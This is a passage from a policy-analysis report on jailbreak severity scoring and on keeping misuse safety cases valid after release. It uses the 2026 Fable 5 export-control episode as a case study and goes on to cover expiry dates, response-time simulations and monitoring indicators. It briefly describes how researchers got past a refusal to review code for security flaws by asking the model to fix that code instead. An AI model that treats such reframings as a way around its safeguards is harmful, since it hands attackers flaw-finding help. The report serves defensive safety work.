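The draft describes three scenarios in which a jailbroken model finds the Log4Shell flaw. Two are set in December 2021, when no other tool can find it, and the jailbreak counts as severe. The third involves a present-day model. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even though the model does essentially the same thing in all three scenarios. The lower rating doesn't break the rule about the floor, because the floor applies only within one assessment, and a later assessment starts from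 the tools available at that time.

Publication and progress therefore move the rating in opposite directions. The table shows ratings for one hypothetical jailbreak over a year in which the developer changes nothing, again with each axis scored from 0 to 4.

| Month | What happens | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponization | Discoverability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | A researcher finds the jailbreak and keeps it private | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 points |
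| March | Someone posts it | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 10 points |
| May | Someone turns it into a simple tool | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 13 points |
| September | A free model gives the same help to anyone who asks | 0 | not scored | not scored | not scored | CJS-0 |

Attackers can first obtain the jailbreak in March, and by May people with little skill can use it. The rating drops in September because attackers no longer need this model, so the public is no safer than in May. Reporting the added risk against two baselines, as with open-weight models, would make this clear.

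The comparison can also be circular. If jailbreaks of two companies' models unlock the same ability, each company could claim that the jailbreak of its own model adds nothing because the other's is available. Counting only what other tools can do without a jailbreak would avoid this, but it would ignore an alternative that real attackers have.

### What software security learned about scores

Both proposals for AI resemble the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* warns that CVSS worked well as a common language but badly as a way to decide what to fix. It cites research in which choosing flaws by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The score leaves out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and what the affected system can reach. The same jailbreak can do more harm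 to a company through an agent that can change its live systems than through a customer service chatbot.

Software security filled part of the gap with a second score that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. AI developers may be able to do better, because they run their own models and can search their records. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks. When a new attack is found, a developer with such records can look for people who have already used it. A search that finds nobody is only moderately reassuring, since it may miss reworded versions of the attack.

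It also matters who scores an attack's severity. Gleave, whose organisation tests models for many developers before release, writes with Barton-Cooper in AI Frontiers that the companies listen to reports but dispute how severe the problems are. Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body to own the severity scale, and suggests OWASP, a non-profit security organisation with its own scoring project. Its author is a founding member of that project, but the objection to companies grading their own failures doesn't depend on that membership. CNAS would give the job to two US government bodies, the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would reproduce each jailbreak and try it on other companies' models.

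In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed an industry scale for grading jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as a CVSS-style scale based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria are close to the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. An industry scale would make ratings from different companies easier to compare, but the Forum's members make the models whose jailbreaks it would grade.

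### What Amazon found in Fable 5

The best public test of these ideas happened before any of the scales existed. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and only trusted partners could use it. Two days later, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon phoned administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had jailbroken the new model. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

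On 12 June the Commerce Department put both models under export controls, which barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and the main news accounts trace the order to the Amazon report, while 0DIN blamed the screenshots from Pliny.

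The fullest description of the report comes from Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to review it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems. When the researchers asked it to fix the code instead, it did, and they manually turned its output into scripts that tested the fixes. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to find flaws.

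Anthropic adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. This is closer to Moussouris's account than it sounds, because a script may test a patch by attempting the attack.

### Who disputed its severity

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it gave attackers nothing new. The company tested other models and found that GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8 all spotted the flaws that Fable 5 had found in the report. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, and outsiders can't easily repeat the test while the report is private.

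Moussouris went further and denied that the technique was a bypass, because defenders need a model for fixing bugs. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, but she told The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. The letter is useful evidence that other models could already do this kind of work, but weak evidence about the report, because Moussouris says the other signatories hadn't read the report.

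The administration saw a national security threat. A source familiar with its thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and had dismissed the problem as isolated when it should have fixed it or paused access. An official also said that other models were not a comparable threat because they didn't surpass the bar that Mythos had set. Anthropic seems to have been judging what this jailbreak had unlocked, while officials seem to have been worried about what the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed.

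Officials may also have had a more serious jailbreak in mind. According to AiNews' *Anthropic Fable 5 Shutdown Raises Questions About U.S. AI Oversight*, Ars Technica reported concern about a method that could get past safeguards for chemistry and biology as well as cybersecurity. That doesn't match the report Moussouris read, so it could have been a second finding, perhaps Pliny's, or an exaggerated account of the first.

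On Anthropic's scale, the published descriptions of the Amazon technique suggest roughly these scores:

| Axis | Evidence | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Other public models found the same flaws and wrote the same demonstration | Zero, if Anthropic's tests are right |
| Breadth | It worked on several flaws, in existing code and in code written for the test | Above zero |
| Ease of weaponization | The request was simple, but the researchers needed several manual steps afterwards | Middling |
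| Discoverability | The report was private, but a programmer could use the same wording by chance | High |

The result is CJS-0 only because of the first row. If the technique had reached abilities that only Mythos had, the capability gain would have been high, and the jailbreak would have been dangerous and very easy to find. Almost the whole dispute therefore depends on a comparison between models, which a neutral laboratory could have made in a few days. It would be better if someone other than Anthropic did the scoring, since Anthropic outlined the scale on the day the controls ended and the rule about zero capability gain decides the case in its favour.

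### What a claim about obtainable attacks would have concluded

A safety case for Fable 5 based on obtainable attacks would have had to count the Amazon technique as obtainable almost from the start, because anyone could have found it for free in very little time. People could copy it from 12 June, when Anthropic's statement described it in a sentence. Axios reports that access to Fable 5 ended at about 10 pm that day, so the technique was both public and usable on the model for a few hours at most.

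The attack still would not have defeated the claim. If Anthropic's comparison is right, an attacker who used the technique gained nothing over one who asked GPT-5.5, so Fable 5 added almost no harm. The developer would have recorded the attack and kept the model available. Compared with a world without AI, the technique did add some risk, but so did every other model that could do the same work. Anthropic's comparison included several of its own older models. A developer shouldn't be allowed to justify a new model by pointing to its older ones, but GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 are enough to support the conclusion here.

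Anthropic blocked the technique anyway, by training a new classifier that stops it in over 99% of cases. Access returned on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to fix the problem would weaken the model for defenders. By the reasoning above, the fix made the public very little safer, though it may have been necessary to restore access to the model.

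### What it would have missed

The Amazon technique was probably not the most serious attack on Fable 5 that anyone had in June. CNAS, citing the model's documentation, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. Anthropic said on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, so the institute's jailbreak presumably worked on a limited range of requests, but how much it unlocked is not public.

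A claim about obtainable attacks doesn't cover this jailbreak, because the institute doesn't give or sell its attacks to strangers. Fable 5's clean result in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* doesn't cover it either, and wouldn't cover the universal jailbreak that Pliny said in July he was withholding. On Anthropic's scale, the institute's jailbreak would score 0 for discoverability but could score well above the Amazon technique for capability gain.

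The speed of the work also matters, because if one skilled team needed only days, another might succeed in weeks and not report what it found. In June 2026, that possibility probably deserved more of the government's attention than a request to fix some code.

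## Keeping the safety argument valid as public attacks improve

The claim that a model withstands the best attack people can copy or buy may become false from one day to the next, even if the model hasn't changed. The claim depends partly on which attacks exist, which the developer can't control.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) listed when and how to update a safety case after release as an open research question. Some developers' policies still do not answer it. Google DeepMind commits in its Frontier Safety Framework only to updating its safety cases "if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises the company for not explaining what would make an update necessary, and gives it 23% for monitoring whether its safeguards still work.

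### Three ways to write the claim

A developer can date the safety claim and set when it expires. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a safety case for an imaginary company, RobotCorp, in which the claim is valid for three months. If the underlying model changes in that time, say from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 2.6, the system loses permission to merge its work until someone revalidates the case.

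How long a safety claim should last before it expires depends on how often new attacks defeat it. Suppose this happens at random, twice a year on average. The chance that a claim stays true for *t* weeks is then e^(−t/26), or about 61% for three months. A developer that wanted to be 90% sure the claim would stay true until it expired would have to let it expire after 19 days.

An expiry date also needs clear conditions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. The argument extends to "immediate successors" within four months, but the reviewers object that this limit is informal and has no measurable criteria. They want developers to state which events require a new assessment and when the case stops holding, because otherwise even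 a good case "degrades silently".

A second option is for the developer to make an open-ended claim and accept a duty to restore it whenever it fails. The developer then promises that failures will be short, for example that no public jailbreak will keep risk above the threshold for more than ten days. Anthropic expected public universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, which is close to this kind of claim. That limit would allow between 7 and 15 jailbreaks a year if each took five days to fix, but only one or two if each took 30 days.

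Developers can repair some safeguards quickly. In 2025, Anthropic needed 30 to 40 minutes to train a new classifier and one or two hours to evaluate it, though putting it into use could take days. When the company trained a classifier on variations of jailbreaks from the earlier half of its testers' prompts, the attack success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the share of harmless biology questions wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic expected attacks that exposed a fundamental weakness to take weeks or months to fix.

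The third option is to leave a margin by testing against attacks stronger than any now public. For instance, the developer could give its testers $50,000 when the adversary class has $5,000. Safeguards can have a margin too. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a minor jailbreak would unlock only those requests.

A margin protects well against gradual improvement. If the cost of finding a working attack halves every four months, a tenfold margin lasts about 13 months. A margin protects much less well against a leak, because somebody could publish an attack tomorrow that is stronger than anything the developer tested. A developer also can't honestly claim a margin over the best experts while the AI Security Institute keeps breaking every model it tests.

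A sensible safety case would combine a dated statement of the test results, a promised response time for failures that occur before the next test, and enough margin to keep risk acceptable during the response.

### A month to respond

Clymer and colleagues build their safety case around a promised response time. Their hypothetical developer releases the model only if its estimated risk is below the threshold, and keeps the red team working after release. If an evaluation predicts that risk will cross the threshold, the developer has a one-month grace period to improve the safeguards or restrict access. They say that the length of this period is arbitrary.

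A simulation of a sudden failure tests whether a month is short enough. Attempts at misuse start at random times, and a universal jailbreak appears on a chosen day. People partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the speed of someone with an unguarded model. The average of many runs shows how fast the risk rises. With the example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold.

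The simulation rests on three assumptions:

- Once the safeguards fail, the assistant is as helpful as it would be without them.
- A person's progress from then on depends only on how far they have got and which assistant is available.
- The jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt, or when.

The first assumption is cautious, since many jailbreaks make a model's answers worse. The published pseudo-code is also cautious because, read literally, it counts the progress made before the jailbreak twice, which would make the estimated risk rise too fast.

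The month starts when the developer identifies the growing risk, but attackers can start as soon as they have the jailbreak. If searchers typically find an attack three weeks after someone posts it, attackers could have about seven weeks. Seven weeks is still less than three months, but the margin is much smaller than it first appears.

### How much the three months depends on the threshold

The hypothetical project from earlier shows how sensitive this result is. A hundred people start it each year, and the average person is willing to spend 10 weeks on it. The project takes 50 weeks with a safeguarded model and 30 with one without safeguards. Suppose the work of evading safeguards is spread evenly over the project, and a universal jailbreak appears and stays usable.

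| Time since the jailbreak appeared | Added successes, as a yearly rate |
|---|---|
| Before it appeared | 0.43 |
| First day | 0.88 |
| 4 weeks | 1.2 |
| 10 weeks | 1.9 |
| 20 weeks | 4.0 |
| Just before 30 weeks | 8.0 |
| After 30 weeks | 4.7 |

The temporary peak occurs because people who started at different times all speed up and finish closer together. The developer has a little over ten weeks to respond if its threshold is 2 successes a year, 11 days if it is 1, and no time if it is 0.5. A developer therefore can't reuse the three-month figure and has to run the simulation with its own estimates and threshold.

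### Answers that a fix can't take back

Suppose the developer closes the jailbreak after four weeks. Everyone who used it has gained a lead of up to 2.7 weeks, so more of them will finish before they give up. The four weeks lead to about 0.19 extra successes in total, more than nine-tenths of which come after the fix.

This calculation assumes that attackers keep asking two questions a week. If they all asked their remaining questions at once and saved the answers, the four weeks would lead to about 1.75 extra successes. Even a fix within a day would still allow about 1.4, because by then all the attackers would have what they needed.

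That is a worst case, since not everyone would hear of the jailbreak on the first day or have all their questions ready. But it suggests that limiting how many sensitive answers one account can get in a day may matter as much as a fast repair. It also suggests that a safety case should report the total harm expected from a failure as well as the time until the risk crosses the threshold.

### Newcomers

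The assumption that a jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts is the hardest to defend. The copying in the Tensor Trust game modestly supports it, but nobody has comparable data on people who want to build weapons.

In the invented example, newcomers wouldn't shorten the time available to respond, because they need at least 30 weeks to succeed and the risk crosses a threshold of 2 long before then. They could still add a lot to the eventual harm. Suppose the news attracts 50 extra people, who save all the answers before the developer closes the jailbreak. About 5% of them will last the 30 weeks, so they add roughly 2.5 successes, months after the developer thought it had dealt with the problem.

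### Harm that takes days

A grace period works only when causing harm takes much longer than responding to a jailbreak. For example, an attack might take three days and be attempted 100 times a year, and a jailbreak might raise its chance of success from 1% to 50%. There are about eight attempts in a month, so a response that takes a month allows about four extra successes. A response within a day reduces the expected number of extra successes to about 0.13. But if news of the jailbreak attracts 50 newcomers before the fix, about 25 of them succeed.

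Clymer and colleagues leave such fast harms as an open question. In 2025, Anthropic also excluded threats that don't involve weeks of interaction from its main analysis, and acknowledged that its protection was weaker where a little guidance is enough. This gap matters most for cyberattacks.

When a successful attack could quickly lead to harm, the developer has to prevent the first success, so the safety claim must rest mainly on a margin of safety. The developer could also limit the most dangerous abilities to users whose identity it has checked, and automatically suspend suspicious sessions while staff investigate. These measures inconvenience many honest users, which is a reason to apply them only to requests that could lead to such fast harms.

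### Tying claims to live indicators

A developer that has promised to respond to changes can do so only if it notices them. In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases, which connect claims to measurements that the developer keeps up to date. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe this as a system for partly automating safety case revisions. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated it on a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities.

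The measurements are called safety performance indicators, a term from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles. Each indicator is tied to a particular claim, which no longer holds if the measurement crosses a set threshold. Lagging indicators count past failures, such as accidents, while leading indicators give earlier warning. A misuse safety case has to depend on leading indicators, because a developer can't wait for several catastrophes to learn whether its safeguards work.

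*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) gives a way to recalculate confidence in a claim as new measurements arrive. Herd and Heinemann tested it in simulated driving, on software that detects traffic cones. In tests before use, the software found 2,334 cones and missed 106. They convert these counts into 95.6% belief in the claim, 4.3% disbelief and a tiny remainder of uncertainty, then add more uncertainty because the test data might be poor. During use, confidence rises slowly while the measured indicator stays within its limit and falls immediately when the indicator goes outside it.

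One confirmed counterexample to a claim about the best obtainable attack should reduce confidence in that claim to zero until the developer fixes the weakness. This immediate penalty suits jailbreaks better than an ordinary average does. Suppose a model goes 200 days without a public universal jailbreak and then someone posts one. A standard estimate of the chance that a given day is safe is (*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2), for *r* good days and *s* bad ones. This estimate would fall only from 99.5% to 99.0%, although the claim is false that day.

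A month without incidents is weaker evidence of safety for an AI model than for a car, because people who have jailbreaks may hold off on using them. This makes it harder to justify gradually raising confidence in the model as such months accumulate.

When a claim fails, developers can revise the affected parts of the safety case without rebuilding all of it. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes ReASSURE, a method for identifying which parts of a case a change affects and deciding which evidence to renew first, taking cost into account. In a misuse safety case, a new jailbreak affects the evidence on how hard the safeguards are to evade, but usually not the estimates of attackers' laboratory skills.

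### Which indicators to watch

Anthropic's 2025 report contains a good starting list of warning signs to monitor. The company watches for public universal jailbreaks, leaked credentials and signs that jailbreaks are worth more than its rewards. If a change could seriously weaken its argument, a senior official must investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. The company also reassesses the whole argument at least once a year. The report sets few numerical thresholds for action, which leaves a lot to judgement at a time when the company may be reluctant to act.

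The table proposes indicators for a claim about obtainable attacks. The trigger values are only illustrations.

| Indicator | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| New public attack | It gets answers to half of a short set of test requests | Run the full test that day, and start work on a fix |
| Price of a jailbreak | A genuine offer falls below twice the class's budget | Treat the attack as obtainable |
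| Stronger open-weight model | It beats the best attacking model used in the last test | Repeat the automated search with the new model, and recalculate the baseline |
| Expert time needed for a break | It halves between two rounds of testing | Halve the time until the claim expires |
| Delay in finding attacks | Searchers are more than a week behind | Add the delay to the assumed exposure |
| Time to fix | A fix misses the promised deadline | Restrict access until it is ready |
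| Filter failure | The filters stop working while the model still answers | Treat it as a public universal jailbreak |

The price trigger is above the budget because prices can fall quickly and several people can share the cost. A stronger open-weight model calls for two actions because people can use it to attack the developer's model and can also use it in place of that model. The first effect could be large, since the success of automated attacks depends heavily on how capable the attacking model is compared with its target.

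If each of the seven indicators had a 5% chance of a false alarm in any week, the developer would face at least one in about 30% of weeks. The developer should therefore start with a response that takes little effort, usually a test, and take more demanding steps only after confirming the alarm. Someone outside the company should also see the readings, because the people who decide whether a trigger has been reached may lose money if it has.

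### How cryptographers retire algorithms

Cryptographers plan for better attacks years in advance. A large enough quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic-curve methods, and although nobody is known to have built one, replacements are already available. Under the draft timetable in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner et al., 2024), NIST would deprecate RSA signatures with 112 bits of security after 2030 and disallow all RSA signatures after 2035. As the security company Encryption Consulting explains, users may still use a deprecated algorithm with restrictions, but a disallowed one is no longer approved.

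Even these dates can change. NIST had expected to disallow public-key methods with 112 bits of security from 1 January 2031. It now plans only to deprecate such signatures then, because organisations will be moving to quantum-resistant methods in the same years. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page still lists the 2024 timetable as a draft, though according to Encryption Consulting the US budget office has already told federal agencies to plan for full migration by 2035.

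A timetable like this is possible because cryptographers know which attack to expect. The method is public, but the machine needed to run it doesn't exist yet. Cryptographers can calculate roughly how large it would have to be, and people can follow progress towards building it. Nobody can do the same for the next jailbreak, which may be a few paragraphs of text that somebody discovers by accident and thousands of people copy that evening. Cryptography has surprises too, as NIST acknowledges in its warnings about new attacks, but its standard algorithms have usually survived years of public study before people rely on them, whereas an AI developer may replace its filters several times in one year.

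AI developers can still adopt the two stages. A developer could announce two dates for a version of its safeguards. After the first, the version would be deprecated, and only vetted customers could use the model with it. After the second, it would be disallowed. The dates would limit how long anyone relies on old tests, though they wouldn't predict when an attack will arrive. Developers could also adopt what cryptographers call agility, the ability to replace an algorithm without rebuilding everything around it. For an AI model, this means being able to replace a classifier within hours, and practising the replacement before an emergency. Clymer and colleagues recommend such drills.

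### When no fix exists

Sometimes the developer won't have a fix before the deadline. In that case, Clymer and colleagues' argument about the worst case holds only if the developer can restrict access.

The developer can restrict access without shutting the model down. It can block a whole topic, or send risky requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does when Fable 5's classifiers block a request and Opus 4.8 answers instead. It can also limit the model to known customers. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the US government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first. Each option leaves some attackers with access, so the developer has to test whether the jailbreak still works under the restriction.

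The last resort is to suspend the model, and the Fable 5 episode shows that a company can do this quickly. Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026 and announced the same day that it was removing access for all users. But the government forced that decision, so the episode is poor evidence of how fast a company would act by choice.

Developers are likely to delay suspending a model because suspension is so disruptive. Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would essentially halt new releases across the industry. The objection was reasonable given the evidence about that jailbreak. But Anthropic also expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. A developer that waits until then to decide what justifies a suspension will be under great pressure to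 conclude that the jailbreak doesn't qualify. It should write the condition into the safety case before release, for example that it will suspend the model if a confirmed public attack exceeds the threshold and no fix or lesser restriction has worked within three days.

Suspending a model also sends attackers to other models. If a rival's model offers the same help, the suspension may achieve little, and the developer's most useful step may be to warn the rival.

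### Models that nobody can withdraw

The developer of an open-weight model can't promise to restore a failed claim, because it can't control the copies people have already downloaded.

A claim that the safeguards will hold until a certain date is therefore of little use, because people will still have their copies of the model after that date. The developer would have to show that the model stays acceptably safe against every attack people will be able to get while the model is still useful to them. Users can already remove the safeguards from current models fairly easily, so the cautious assumption is that every attacker has an unguarded copy. The safety case must then rest on what the model cannot do, or on how hard it would be for attackers to use its help.

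Other safety measures have to be taken in the outside world. Clymer and colleagues mention the argument that open-weight models could offset their danger by making society more resilient, for instance by helping people find and fix software weaknesses. They leave this argument out of their safety case. It needs its own evidence, including evidence about whether defenders would finish their repairs before attackers used the model.

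The harm from releasing the weights also accumulates. In the invented example, an unguarded model adds 4.7 successes a year. If it took two years for something equally capable to become available elsewhere, the release would add about 9.5 successes in total, and nothing the developer did afterwards could reduce that number. A developer could lower the total by first offering the model only through its own service, where it can monitor misuse, and publishing the weights later if the evidence supports it. The developer would lose some users by waiting. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* also reports researchers' view that China's embrace of open-weight models is narrowing its gap with the United States, so a rival may release something similar while the developer waits.
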